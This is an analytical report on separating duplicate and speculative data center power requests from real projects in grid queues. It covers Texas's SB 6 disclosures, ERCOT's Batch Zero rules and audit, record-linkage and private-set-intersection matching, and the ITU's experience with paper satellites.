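Power plants have gone through formal connection queues for much longer than data centers, so their outcomes are better documented. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory followed plants whose developers applied for a connection between 2000 and 2018. By the end of 2023, about 19% of the projects and 14% of the requested capacity were operating. Every applicant had had at least five years to build, so these low rates are much stronger evidence of failure than the 1% of requested power now in use in Texas.

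In July 2023, FERC issued Order 2023, which tried to discourage weak applications. The order requires grid operators to study power plants in groups and developers to show control of their land. It also introduced larger deposits and penalties for withdrawing. The penalties generally apply when a withdrawal harms other projects. They rise from twice the developer's study costs at the first stage to 20% of its assigned grid upgrade costs after it signs a connection agreement.

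This design charges a developer little to find out whether a site is workable and much more to withdraw after others have begun to rely on the project. It therefore suits developers who don't yet know what a connection will cost. However, an early-warning authority would get its best evidence of which requests are serious only late in the process.

Nobody can yet say how much the new deposits have raised completion rates. The laboratory's count of capacity waiting in US queues fell from about 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 to about 2,300 GW a year later, but some operators had stopped taking new applications and others hadn't yet put the order into effect. Most developers who applied under the new rules also haven't had enough time to build.

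Data center developers may respond less strongly than power plant developers to the same charges. A solar farm costs very roughly a tenth as much per megawatt as a data center, so the same deposit per megawatt is a much larger share of its budget. The power plant record is good evidence that queues that are cheap to enter fill with projects that fail, but it doesn't show how large a deposit for data centers should be.

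### What an applicant's money can prove

A large deposit shows that the applicant or a backer has money. If the applicant would lose the deposit by withdrawing, paying it also suggests that the applicant sees a reasonable chance of success. A refundable deposit is much weaker evidence about the project, because even an applicant who expects to fail can plan on getting the money back.

Deposits are particularly poor at removing duplicates filed by rich companies. Suppose a company wants one 500 MW data center and posts $25 million in each of four states. If it forfeits three of the deposits, it loses $75 million, or about 1.3% of the $5.8 billion building cost. The company may accept that loss to avoid a year's delay. Prabhakar cites a forecast that large data center builders would spend $602 billion in 2026, and companies of that size are the most likely to qualify for AEP's exemption from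 collateral.

Higher deposits could remove poorly funded land speculators, so a larger share of the remaining requests would come from companies that are likely to build somewhere but haven't decided where. An authority would then have fewer false alarms, but a larger share of them would be errors about location.

A long contract with a minimum bill is better evidence that a request has no duplicates. Few companies would agree to pay for 85% of the power at four data centers for up to 12 years if they wanted only one. But a company can pay for studies in several places and wait for the results before it signs, so duplicates may remain until then. AEP's signed projects are due by 2030, so an authority could still have several years of warning after the duplicates are gone.

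Even a signed contract doesn't show what the company intends to do with the computers. A cryptocurrency miner can post the same deposit as an AI company, and either can later decide that paying a penalty is cheaper than building. An authority that uses these payments as evidence should record how much of each payment the applicant would lose by withdrawing. In Texas, a $25 million payment would have been a serious commitment under the March draft, but under the adopted rule it may be little more than proof that the applicant could raise the money.

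## Can duplicate requests be found and matched?

Texas Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025, requires developers of large loads to disclose whether they have a similar request pending elsewhere in the state. Asking developers is the obvious way to find duplicates, because only the developer knows whether it wants one data center or two. But legislators changed the question several times before passing the bill, and the final version misses many duplicates.

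### How the Texas disclosure duty changed

*S.B. No. 6*, introduced by state senators King and Schwertner in February 2025, would have required developers to disclose any "duplicate request," inside or outside Texas, if its approval would lead them to withdraw or materially change the Texas one. A month later, King's *Committee Substitute for S.B. No. 6* (2025) replaced "duplicate" with "substantially similar" and added requests that would delay the Texas project. The Texas Legislature's enacted *S.B. No. 6* covers only requests in Texas.

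| Version | Requests covered | Where | Details of the other request | Who may see the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Duplicate | Inside or outside Texas | Not specified | The utility |
| Senate committee | Substantially similar | Inside or outside Texas | Regulator may not require project-specific details | The utility, the regulator and ERCOT |
| Enacted law | Substantially similar | Texas only | Developer may withhold or anonymize sensitive details | The utility, the regulator and ERCOT |

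The change from "duplicate" to "substantially similar" probably helps, because a developer that asked for 500 MW near Dallas and 450 MW near Houston could have argued that neither request duplicated the other.

The most harmful change is dropping requests outside Texas, because a developer choosing between Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana can now truthfully answer that it has no other similar request in Texas. These duplicates are some of the most important for a national authority to find, because the request that goes ahead determines which state the data center will be in.

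The right to withhold details makes the answers developers do give harder to use. A developer might disclose another request without naming the utility or county. An authority would then know that the developer may drop this request, but not which of the 687 other large projects in the Texas queue is the other one. The enacted wording is still better for matching than the committee's, which would have stopped the regulator from requiring project-specific details.

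The enacted law also has looser limits on sharing than the first draft, which would have kept each answer inside the utility that received it. Duplicates often go to different utilities, so nobody could have compared the answers under the draft. The law lets utilities pass answers to the state regulator and ERCOT, but not to each other, another state's regulator or a federal agency. Sensitive customer information that ERCOT obtains is also exempt from the state's public records law. A national authority would probably need its own legal right to the data.

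The law's question covers requests by "the customer" and doesn't mention parent companies or affiliates, so a shell company set up for a single site might claim to have only one request. Some developers can also answer no in good faith. A land broker who hopes to sell every site doesn't plan to drop one when another succeeds, and a developer competing for a tenant may have only one site to offer.

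### What developers disclose and who checks it

The statute leaves the exact questions to regulators. According to Blumrosen, under the state's March 2026 draft rule, developers would have answered them when they reached an intermediate agreement, a contract that comes before the final interconnection agreement. An authority would have had no answers about newer requests, because they would not have reached that stage.

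Baker and Goff (2026), writing for the Texas Energy Buyers Alliance in *PGRR Comments*, proposed wording for ERCOT's own rules. Under it, a developer with a similar request would give that request's ERCOT serial number, location, peak demand, expected energization date and utility. The serial number would be the most useful because it identifies the other request exactly. The list leaves out the parent company and the end-use customer.

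Their wording also defines a material change, which would include a delay of at least a year in reaching full demand, a change of 20% or more in peak demand, or a new connection point. Suppose a developer would cut a 500 MW request to 410 MW if a second site won approval. The developer wouldn't have to disclose the second request, because the cut is only 18%.

Baker and Goff wanted ERCOT to limit the question to Texas, as the statute does, and to ask for less competitively sensitive information. They also wanted it to accept the developer's current understanding of the other project, since developers may not yet know the details of sites that are years away. They objected to a requirement to disclose contracts for buying power, which they saw as an intrusion into the state's competitive retail market. NRG Energy asked the regulator to apply the protected status that ERCOT's rules already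 provide to the customer information ERCOT collects.

These are good reasons not to publish the disclosures, since a rival that learned where a developer was applying could file nearby, and landowners could raise their prices. But these reasons are much weaker grounds for stopping ERCOT from comparing requests in confidence. ERCOT already publishes only totals for its queue, as Powell and colleagues note, so matching needn't make developers' secrets public. NRG's request is also compatible with matching.

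In August 2026 ERCOT listed documents, such as equipment purchase orders, that could support the statements developers make to enter Batch Zero. For the disclosure of similar requests, it listed the additional evidence as "N/A." ERCOT may have had little choice, because no document can prove that a developer hasn't applied anywhere else, and evidence of a duplicate has to come from the other requests.

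ERCOT could find some of that evidence in documents it lists for other purposes, such as organizational charts, ownership papers and contracts with end-use customers. Patel (2026) reports in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that the governor's audit order also threatens to deny grid access to projects that don't disclose their ownership. ERCOT's audit plan doesn't mention comparing these documents across projects, but once ERCOT has them, it could do so without asking developers for anything more.

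### How to match requests

Statisticians call this kind of comparison record linkage, and use it, for example, to find the same person in two censuses. An authority with access to the requests could proceed as follows:

1. Put the entries in a common form, with sizes in peak megawatts, dates as the year of energization and addresses as map coordinates.
2. Use ownership papers to replace each applicant with its parent company.
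3. Compare every pair of requests by parent company, end-use customer, size, date and location.
4. Score each pair, giving more points for a likeness that unrelated requests rarely have.
5. Ask the companies involved about pairs with high scores.

Many unrelated developers want about 300 MW in 2029, so a shared size and date should add few points to a match score. A shared parent company should add more. Two requests at neighboring substations may be for one campus, but requests in different states can also be duplicates, so distance shouldn't lower the score.

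In this invented example, five shell companies have each filed one request, and the authority has found out who is behind them:

| Request | Parent company | End-use customer | Size | Energization | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Northgate | Company X | 300 MW | 2029 | Abilene, Texas |
| B | Northgate | Company X | 320 MW | 2029 | Tulsa, Oklahoma |
| C | Eastlake | Company X | 300 MW | 2029 | San Antonio, Texas |
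| D | Southfork | Company Y | 600 MW | 2031 | Waco, Texas, north substation |
| E | Southfork | Company Y | 600 MW | 2031 | Waco, Texas, south substation |

The authority gives a pair of requests three points for having the same parent company, three for the same customer, and one each for sizes within 20% of each other, the same year, and locations less than 50 miles apart.

| Pair | Score from size, date and place | Score with parent and customer added |
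|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 8 |
| A and C | 2 | 5 |
| B and C | 2 | 5 |
| D and E | 3 | 9 |
| Each of the other six pairs | 0 | 0 |

The authority asks about every pair with at least five points. Northgate says it will build in Abilene or Tulsa, but not both. Company X says it will rent only one of the three sites offered to it. Southfork says its Waco campus needs 600 MW in total and that it doesn't know which substation has room. The five requests, which total 2,120 MW, are therefore for two projects that need about 900 MW. The authority can issue one alert for Waco and another that lists Abilene, Tulsa and San Antonio.

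The scores alone could not have shown which requests were duplicates. If Southfork needed both connections, Waco would be a single project of 1,200 MW. If Company X wanted two sites, there would be three projects instead of two.

The Texas disclosure requirement would have revealed only the link between the two Waco requests. Northgate would not have had to disclose the Tulsa request, and Eastlake had no second request to disclose. An authority that relied on these disclosures would have counted four projects. The first draft of the bill would have required Northgate to disclose the Tulsa request too, reducing the count to three.

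### Rival developers and their shared customer

Northgate and Eastlake may not know about each other's requests, so they can't be relied on to disclose them. The two requests have similar sizes and dates, but so do many unrelated requests. Only the customer's name shows that they are competing for the same project. If Eastlake withheld the name, the San Antonio request would appear to be for a separate data center.

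An authority could get the name of the prospective customer from each developer, or ask large technology companies which sites they are considering. The second approach might take less work, since a few companies are behind many of the largest projects. It would still miss requests from developers that apply before they have approached any customer.

A shared customer is also weaker evidence when that customer is building many data centers. Suppose four companies are each behind 20% of all requests, and many small customers account for the rest. Two unrelated requests would have the same customer about 16% of the time (4 × 0.2²). If 90% of true duplicates have the same customer on file, a shared customer multiplies the odds that two requests are duplicates by 0.9 / 0.16, or about 5.6. With 50 equally active companies instead, unrelated requests would share a customer only 2% of the time,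 and a shared customer would multiply the odds by 45.

Accidental matches become a serious problem in a long queue. The 688 large projects in Texas form 236,328 pairs. If one in a thousand unrelated pairs scored high enough to investigate, the authority's staff would have about 236 false matches to review.

The authority also shouldn't delete a request just because it matches another, since Company X might eventually build in both Abilene and San Antonio. It should keep every request on file, note which ones belong together, and ask again when a company signs a contract or starts construction.

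### How PJM's utilities try to avoid double counting

PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., and its utilities send it their forecasts of new large loads, so it is in a good position to find duplicates across state lines. But the utilities rely mainly on contracts to keep projects that will be built elsewhere out of their forecasts.

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025), a letter from the state's consumer advocate to PJM's board, describes how the utilities' methods differed. Dominion, the main utility in Virginia's data center region, has customers sign an engineering letter, then a construction letter and finally an electric service agreement, each with a larger commitment than the last. AEP has its Ohio tariff. PPL told PJM that it had contracts with its future customers but described their terms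 only in general. ComEd, which serves the Chicago area, was still waiting for Illinois regulators to decide on its proposed terms.

None of the checks described in the letter compares one utility's customers with another's, so a company could sign early letters with several utilities for one data center. Dominion's forecast seems to have followed its past rate of connecting large loads. That method could keep duplicates from inflating Dominion's total, but it wouldn't show which requests were duplicates.

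In its guidance, PJM asks utilities what their customers have agreed to. The advocate complains that the guidance doesn't require utilities to use uniform contracts, disclose how much each customer has committed, or report what stage each contract has reached.

The utilities' forecasts for 2030 totaled about 60 GW of new large loads, compared with 33 GW in PJM's previous forecast. The advocate notes that the US Department of Energy expected only 50 GW of new data center load nationwide by then, about 15 GW of it in PJM's territory. Building the 32 GW that was forecast for 2028 would cost around $1 trillion at the advocate's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt. Five leading AI companies reportedly planned to spend $325 billion on data centers nationwide in 2025.

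These comparisons are good evidence that the total was too high, but they don't show how much of the excess came from duplicates. Utilities may also have included speculative or oversized requests, and the federal estimate could be too low. The advocate represents customers, who benefit from a lower forecast. Utilities have an incentive to forecast high, particularly because PJM spreads half the cost of major regional lines across its whole territory. Other utilities' customers would therefore pay for much of any mistake.

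The advocate wants PJM to discount forecasts for duplicates and failed projects, as ERCOT does, and to look for ways to disclose anonymized data about individual projects. A discount could correct the total, but it wouldn't identify which requests duplicate each other. Anonymized data could identify them only if every utility used the same code for the same company. If Dominion called Company X "Customer 17" and AEP called it "Customer 4," the data wouldn't show that both requests came from the same company.

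### Comparing lists without revealing them

Two authorities might want to find duplicates without showing each other their full lists, particularly if they belong to rival countries. Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that lets them find the entries they have in common while keeping the rest secret.

In one common version, both sides use the same public formula to turn each company's name into a number, h. Each side picks a secret exponent, a or b, and raises its own numbers to that power. It divides each result by a large prime number and keeps only the remainder. The two sides then exchange lists, and each applies its own exponent to the numbers it has received. Because

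(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ

a company on both lists ends up as the same number, whichever exponent came first.

Here is a tiny example in which the prime is 23, the Texas authority's secret exponent is 3 and the Oklahoma authority's is 5:

| Entry | Number for the name | After its own side's exponent | After both exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate, on the Texas list | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Eastlake, on the Texas list | 4 | 18 | 3 |
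| Northgate, on the Oklahoma list | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Westbrook, on the Oklahoma list | 2 | 9 | 16 |

Both lists now contain 12, so the authorities know they have a company in common. They can't read the other entries. Anyone could break an example this small by trying every exponent, but real systems use numbers so large that this would be impractical. Each side usually also learns the length of the other's list.

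The basic method finds only exact matches. "Northgate Inc." and "Northgate Incorporated" would produce unrelated numbers. The authorities could avoid this by using the parent company's Legal Entity Identifier, a standard 20-character code. Sizes are harder to standardize. If the authorities grouped requests into bands of 200 to 300 MW and 300 to 400 MW, requests for 295 and 305 MW would not match. Wider or overlapping bands would catch more duplicates but also produce more accidental matches.

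A dishonest authority could also find out what is on the other list by guessing. Only a limited number of companies build very large data centers, so it could add all of them to its own list and see which ones matched. More detailed entries wouldn't help much. With 50 companies, ten possible years, ten size bands and 50 states, there are only 250,000 combinations, which a computer could test quickly. The authorities could limit the length of the lists, or require a utility's digital signature on every entry so that guesses wouldn't count. A government that controlled its utilities might still be able to obtain false signatures.

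Encryption also can't correct false information. If Northgate's Oklahoma shell company named a false parent, the two requests wouldn't match. A government that wanted to hide a site could leave it off its list. Finding no match would therefore be weak evidence that a request had no duplicate.

Encryption is unnecessary within Texas because ERCOT can already obtain information from different utilities. It would be more useful between grid operators or countries that have no common authority. Harack and colleagues' proposed check on declared data centers would use a similar secure comparison.

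Technology companies already use private set intersection for tasks such as checking whether a customer's password is on a list of stolen ones. There is no public record of a utility, grid operator or government trying it on power requests. ERCOT and the Southwest Power Pool could run a useful trial, since both operate in parts of Texas and a developer might apply for power in both territories.

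## What shows that a requested data center is real?

Matching can show that two requests belong to the same project, but not that anyone will build it. An authority needs other evidence for that, such as contracts, permits and work at the site. In 2026 Texas began to check this kind of evidence for several hundred projects. It first set entry rules for Batch Zero, ERCOT's joint study of its more mature requests, and then the governor ordered an audit.

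### How Batch Zero sorts projects

The rules in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) divide large loads into three classes. "Base load" projects keep the power that earlier studies or agreements gave them. "Studied load" projects enter the joint study, which will determine how much power each developer can have in each year from 2028 to 2032. All other projects must wait for a later study. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026) that a project's class affects its place in the queue, its share of the power and the security it owes. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim base load status.

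Some projects count as base load because they are already running. Others qualify because they helped justify new power lines in a 2024 study of the Permian Basin, the oil region of West Texas. The rule doesn't require the Permian projects to show a deed, a deposit or a customer.

A project that isn't running yet but has valid studies can also become base load in two main ways, which ERCOT calls "advancing" and "committed." Studied load has easier conditions:

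| Evidence | Advancing (base load) | Committed (base load) | Studied load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Deed, lease or purchase agreement | Deed, lease or purchase agreement | Any of these, or an option |
| End-use customer | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Orders for equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Local approvals | Not required | Required, if any apply | Not required |
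| Construction contracts | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Payment for the site's own connection | Required | Required | Not required |
| Financial security for wider grid upgrades | Required, but can be zero | Required, but can be zero | Required |

A project must have builders to count as "committed", but it doesn't need a customer. Its developer could put up the building before looking for a tenant, so the request might be speculative even though the data center is likely to be built. An "advancing" project has a customer but may still be waiting for a zoning decision that could stop it.

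A single site can have projects in different classes. According to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Gets Conditional ERCOT Status for 1 GW at Texas Sites*, the data center company Core Scientific has 300 MW of existing load at its Pecos site and another 300 MW that ERCOT has conditionally classed as studied load. A planned 431 MW at its Hunt site qualified as "advancing," and construction has begun. Two loads at a Denton site are exempt from Batch Zero, including one of 74 MW, just below the 75 MW threshold.

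### How much passed the first filter

Vegas gave Texas legislators a preliminary count of the projects that were eligible on July 28, 2026:

| Status | Projects | GW requested |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, class not yet decided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 |
| Excluded, no technical model | 47 | 20 |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 |
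| Total | 688 | 498 |

The eligible projects total about 205 GW before rounding. The first filter therefore removed more than half of the requested power, but the remainder was still 2.4 times the grid's record peak of 85.5 GW. Even the projects eligible as base load would add demand equal to about three quarters of that peak.

This filter was a weak test of whether the projects were real, because ERCOT had not yet made final decisions based on land, money or customers. A speculator who applied early and paid for studies could pass, while a serious company that applied in spring 2026 could fail because its site study was unfinished.

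The projects eligible as studied load were also much larger, averaging about 900 MW, compared with about 430 MW for those eligible as base load. This may be because newer campuses are bigger or because developers ask for more power when they have committed less money, but the totals don't show which.

### The governor's audit

Governor Abbott's audit order of August 3, 2026, covered all data centers in the connection process and barred any more from advancing until the audit was done. *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains that ERCOT had already planned to verify Batch Zero projects after announcing their classes and before the study results came out in April 2027. Abbott's order moved the check ahead of the announcement.

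The order also added questions about tax breaks, water use, noise and other effects on communities. Most of these concern whether a project is good for Texas, and a sham project could answer them well. The added questions about who owns and controls a project are more useful for early warning because they help match requests. Those about progress on a private power plant are also more useful, because they can reveal a site that will use more electricity than it takes from the grid.

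ERCOT officials expected to audit about 250 to 300 projects, which had requested 200 GW, according to ABC13's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). A month later, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (Weber, 2026) gave a larger number. The difference probably comes from the 157 data centers and cryptocurrency sites between 25 and 75 MW. ERCOT planned to ask them about community effects but not to verify their evidence.

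ERCOT told utilities on September 3 how it had provisionally classified their projects. It planned to finish collecting evidence in November, file its verification report on December 10, 2026, and discuss the report with the regulator a week later. At the start of December, ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* web page had the audit's questions and forms but no results.

The report should show how many projects failed verification or didn't respond. It probably won't show how many serious projects the entry rules excluded, because ERCOT is verifying only the projects it conditionally let in.

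### What rests on the developer's word

For most of the evidence, developers initially had to give only a sworn statement. ERCOT has listed the documents it might ask for to check these statements:

| Fact | What ERCOT required at first | What it may ask for in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Developer's sworn statement, with a deed, lease, purchase agreement or option | Site design |
| End-use customer | Developer's sworn statement | Contract with the customer, or the developer's own electricity agreement |
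| Long-lead equipment | Developer's sworn statement | Purchase orders and delivery schedules |
| Local approvals | Developer's sworn statement | Permits, orders or resolutions |
| Construction contracts | Developer's sworn statement | The contracts and the substation builder's license |
| Security and connection payments | Utility's confirmation | Bank statement, letter of credit or proof of transfer |
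| Work at the site | Nothing | Inspection of some sites |

A notary must witness each sworn statement, but checks who is signing, not whether the statement is true. The statements are useful mainly because ERCOT must remove a project from Batch Zero if it finds that a statement is false in any important respect. ERCOT must also remove a project if the developer doesn't answer ERCOT's questions in time. The threat of removal is credible only if ERCOT compares the statements with contracts and purchase orders.

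The utility's confirmation is more independent because the utility can check whether it has received the payment. Optimism is much less likely to distort that check than to distort a forecast of how much power customers will want in 2032.

An "advancing" developer must state that it has ordered construction of the equipment that will connect its site. If the utility is building that equipment, it will have received the order, so ERCOT could get this fact, too, from the utility instead of the developer.

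ERCOT planned to inspect only some of the base load sites that had asked to connect before April 1, 2027. An inspector should find buildings and electrical equipment at such a site, so an empty field would be very strong evidence against the developer's schedule. The site of a data center due in 2031 would probably be an empty field whether or not the project was real. Inspections therefore work best close to the connection date, when there is little warning time left.

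### Faulty filings from real projects

Developers also had to submit a computer model of how their site would respond to a grid disturbance, such as a sudden drop in voltage. By August 20, ERCOT had reviewed 290 of these models and found only about 18% acceptable on the first review. An authority that treated a rejected model as a sign that the project wasn't real would have dismissed more than four in five of these projects.

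Such a high failure rate suggests that the task was difficult or the instructions were unclear. ERCOT mentioned that developers submitted their data in widely varying ways, and it gave them 24 days to fix any problems. A rejected model would count against a project only if real projects passed more often than others, and nobody has published that comparison. A corrected model isn't strong evidence that a project is real, because a speculator can pay an engineering firm to produce one.

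Developers can also correct other errors. If a document seems to contradict a sworn statement, ERCOT must tell the developer and give it a reasonable chance to explain. If ERCOT moves a project from base load to studied load, the developer has three business days to object. If the new class stands, the developer must post the security for studied load within seven business days of the notice or leave Batch Zero.

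Developers and the grid operator can disagree even about whether a site is already running. ERCOT wrote in *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) that some developers had filed under the rule for sites already energized but did not seem to qualify. It planned to give them 14 business days to submit new evidence under a different rule. The disagreement could easily be over definitions, such as whether a site counts as energized when only its first building is connected.

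By late July, ERCOT had also received 41 requests for exceptions to the entry rules. It did not plan to pursue the 21 from developers who lacked a qualifying study, but it was willing to consider nine about the deadline for financial security. A company that posts its security a few days late has still put up the money.

An authority using the results of such an audit would need to know why each project failed. A forged contract is strong evidence that something is wrong. A missed deadline is much weaker evidence, and a missing study may mean only that the project is new. Recording all of these as "disqualified" would discard most of the information from the audit.

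### What each document is worth

A document is good evidence if a developer would find it hard to get without a real project. It is good early warning only if it also exists long before the data center opens. The invented project below takes four years from its power request to energization:

| Evidence | Months before energization | Who could have it without a real project |
|---|---|---|
| Option on land | 48 | Almost any speculator |
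| Local approval | 40 | A broker preparing a site for sale |
| Payment for the connection | 36 | A speculator with wealthy backers |
| Contract with an end-use customer | 30 | A developer that signs with its own affiliate |
| Orders for long-lead equipment | 24 | A company that can use the equipment elsewhere |
| Construction contract | 15 | A developer that can cancel cheaply |

An option on land is the weakest evidence of site control because its holder can let it expire. ERCOT accepts an option for studied load but not for base load. A deed costs more, but a land broker may have one too. ERCOT also requires the land to be large enough for the planned buildings, so a developer can't use a small plot to support a 1,000 MW request. A missing deed is weak evidence against a new request because some careful operators buy land late.

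**Permits.** Local approval removes one common reason for failure, since neighbors and councils sometimes block data centers. It doesn't show that the applicant has money or a customer. In Texas, a requirement to show local approval may also be easy to meet, because counties generally can't zone land. A developer outside city limits may only need to state that no approval is required and explain why. Where permits exist, an authority can check them with the local government instead of relying on the developer's copy.

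**A customer contract** is probably the best single document for showing both that a data center will be built and where. ERCOT requires the customer to commit to the specific site for at least five years after it reaches full demand, which makes a duplicate request unlikely. The customer's name can also help an authority judge whether the site is for AI.

A contract between two parts of the same company is much weaker evidence than a contract with an independent customer. ERCOT lets developers meet its conditions with an affiliate's documents if both companies sign a form, but one person may sign for both. An authority would need the ownership papers to check whether the customer is independent.

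Evidence of a customer is also weak when a large technology company applies for itself. The company can name itself as the end-use customer at four sites, even if it plans to build at only one. ERCOT may ask for an electricity agreement or similar proof in such cases.

**Equipment orders.** Large transformers and high-voltage switches are expensive, and companies order them early because the manufacturer may need years to deliver. But a company that is building ten data centers can order equipment for all of them and decide later where each piece will go, so its order shows only that it is building somewhere. A delivery schedule with the site's address is better evidence of the location, although the company may still be able to redirect the shipment.

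If a developer had ordered nothing by late 2026, that would be a serious warning about a site due in early 2027 but almost no evidence against one due in 2031.

**A construction contract** can help show that a project is real. ERCOT requires a "committed" developer to have a binding contract that covers all the work on its planned facilities, plus a contract with a licensed substation builder. An outside builder has its own staff and schedule to protect, so an authority could ask whether the builder has reserved workers and when it expects to start. But the rule doesn't set a minimum penalty for canceling, and a contract that the developer can end for a small fee before work begins shows little more commitment than an option to build. Construction contracts also come late in a project.

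A developer's payment for a power line to one site suggests that the data center is real. It also suggests where the data center will be, because the line can't be moved to another state. A wealthy speculator might still pay for the connection, because it makes the land more valuable. A low deposit doesn't necessarily mean that a request is speculative. For example, ERCOT sets the security at zero for some base load projects if their studies show that the grid needs no upgrades to serve them.

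These documents are rarely independent, because a lender may require the land, permits and customer contract before it pays for equipment.

### Evidence that doesn't come from the applicant

An authority can check some facts without asking the developer or the utility. Satellite images can show a site's progress, and permits and company statements can help identify its owner and planned size. The research group Epoch AI combines these sources in a public database of large AI data centers.

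Epoch AI estimates a data center's power partly from the cooling equipment visible on or beside its buildings. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a site with more chips needs more cooling. The estimate is uncertain because similar-looking fans can run at different speeds and an owner may install more cooling than the site needs. But an early-warning authority doesn't need great accuracy. A site estimated at 300 MW would still count as a large load in Texas if it drew only 150 MW.

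The bigger limitation is that satellites can't detect a project until someone changes the land. If the hypothetical four-year project took a year to build, the first clearing might appear three years after the power request and 12 months before energization. At that stage, the site could still turn out to be a warehouse. Builders might install the cooling equipment only in the last few months, so an authority that waited to count fans could estimate the site's size fairly well but would have very little time to act.

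Large campuses usually give more warning because companies build them in stages. An authority that saw the first building go up could watch the rest of the land for years. That building would also make a power request for the whole campus more believable, although the company could still stop after one building.

Permit records can appear before any work is visible. An application for backup generators or gas turbines may list their number and size, which gives a rough upper limit on how much power they can supply. These records are useful for finding a data center that plans to generate its own electricity and has never filed a power request. They are less useful when a company applies under an unfamiliar subsidiary's name or the local government doesn't publish applications.

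Political decisions can also interrupt the permit record. In November 2026, Texas environmental regulators resumed reviewing data center permits, months after an order from Governor Abbott had halted the projects (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). Anyone who counted newly approved permits that fall could have mistaken the pause for a loss of interest among developers.

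Equipment manufacturers know what they have shipped and often where it went. If a manufacturer confirmed that it had delivered six large transformers to a site, that would be strong evidence of a project that needs a lot of power. Customs records could provide similar evidence for imported equipment. Manufacturers normally keep this information confidential, so a government would probably need a law to obtain it. A delivery of AI chips would show what the computers are for, which permits and transformers do not, but the chips may arrive only shortly before the site begins to use them.

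Private trackers already combine several kinds of evidence, but their lists can be far from complete. The Enverus consultancy's forecast, which Haubert describes, started from 197 Texas projects, while ERCOT counted 688 about six weeks later. Enverus may have left out some requests because they were too new or too vague. Even so, an authority relying on such a list could have missed hundreds of requests, with no way to tell how many of them were real.

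Epoch AI's record has a related weakness as a test of early warning. Its researchers find many sites through news reports and company announcements, so the record can't show how many data centers they would have found if the owners had kept quiet. A fair test would start with a region's power requests and ask analysts to find the real projects before the owners announced them. The analysts would also need to search for sites with no power request, because a test limited to requests could never reveal them.

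## How did the satellite registry deal with filings for satellites never launched?

Governments have faced a similar problem with satellites since the 1980s. Two satellites that use the same radio frequencies from nearby positions can interfere with each other, so states file their planned networks with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. They file for private companies as well as their own agencies, and have filed for far more satellites than anyone has launched.

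### What a filing secures

A state begins with advance publication, in which it announces the satellite's orbit, frequencies, service area and planned starting date. This step gives the state no right to use the frequencies, but the ITU's *Report on Resolution 18 of the Plenipotentiary Conference Kyoto, 1994* (1997) describes it as a useful "early warning" to others. The next step is coordination, in which the state negotiates with states whose satellites might suffer interference. Finally, it notifies the ITU of the agreed frequencies, and the ITU enters them in its master register.

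In many frequency bands, the first state to file has priority. Later applicants must coordinate with it even if nobody has started building its satellite. Before 1997, a filing could keep its place for nine years. Filing cost almost nothing, and the state paid no penalty if the satellite never flew. The ITU report concluded that the system imposed "virtually no costs or risks" on those who filed for "paper satellites", which existed only in the paperwork.

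States had similar motives to data center developers. Some filed to block rivals or to pass the rights to someone else. Others asked for more power or coverage than their satellites needed. A state that planned two satellites might file for ten positions because it couldn't know which two it would be able to coordinate. After it launched both, its other eight filings stayed in the queue.

The best-known early case is Tonga, a Pacific island country of about 100,000 people. *ITU's Cost Recovery* (Sung, 2004) reports that Tonga began filing for an excessive number of orbital positions in the mid-1980s, intending to lease them to satellite operators. Other countries did the same, and operators with real plans then had to file for extra positions to have a good chance of getting any. *Paralysis by Phantom* (Lyall, 1996) warned that filings for satellites nobody was likely to launch could paralyze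 the whole procedure. By 2000, a new filing waited three years before the ITU processed it.

### Contract details without verification

At a 1997 conference, ITU members reduced the maximum time between filing and first use from nine years to seven. They also adopted a rule called administrative due diligence, which took effect on November 22 of that year. The current version, in the ITU's *Administrative due diligence applicable to some satellite radiocommunication services* (2023), requires a state to name the satellite's manufacturer and launch provider. The state must also give the dates of both contracts, the delivery and launch windows, the number of satellites bought and the launch site. The ITU cancels the filing if this information hasn't arrived within 30 days after the deadline for first use.

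ITU staff check that the form is complete but don't check its accuracy. The information also comes too late to give early warning, since by the current deadline the satellite should already be in orbit. The committee that designed the rule in 1997 wanted the details about two years before launch. It couldn't ask for them much earlier, because operators normally sign these contracts only two or three years ahead.

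The ITU's *Evaluation of the administrative due diligence procedure for satellite networks* (2015) found that, in the early years, the rule had "not yet had any impact" on unused reservations, though the ITU didn't expect the full effect to be visible before November 2003. Staff had canceled 36 networks under the rule, but all 36 had reached the old nine-year limit and would have lapsed anyway. When the ITU asked states for contract details, the states generally requested the longest extension available.

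The queue also kept growing. *Paper Satellites* (Oberst, 2000) reported 1,352 cases awaiting coordination in December 1999, almost twice as many as in January 1998. A year later, *More On Paper Satellites* (Oberst, 2001) reported that delays were still getting worse. Demand for real satellites was rising too, so the longer queue doesn't prove that the rule had no effect. A direct review of old entries achieved a little more. ITU staff examined 460 networks that states said were in use and planned to cancel at least 26.

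States could also exploit the rules on changing a filing. Luxembourg described one method in the ITU's *Proposals for the Work of the Conference* (2000), a draft for the next conference. If one state announced a satellite at 50° east and a rival announced one at 90° east a year later, the first state could move its filing to 90° east, keep its original date and take priority.

### Processing fees

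Some countries wanted applicants to pay a deposit, which they would lose if they didn't launch. One proposal set it at 1% of the cost of a typical satellite, or about $2.5 million. As a share of the project's cost, that is more than twice the Texas deposit of $50,000 per megawatt. Other countries rejected the idea because, as Sung explains, they feared it would set a precedent for charging for the use of radio frequencies.

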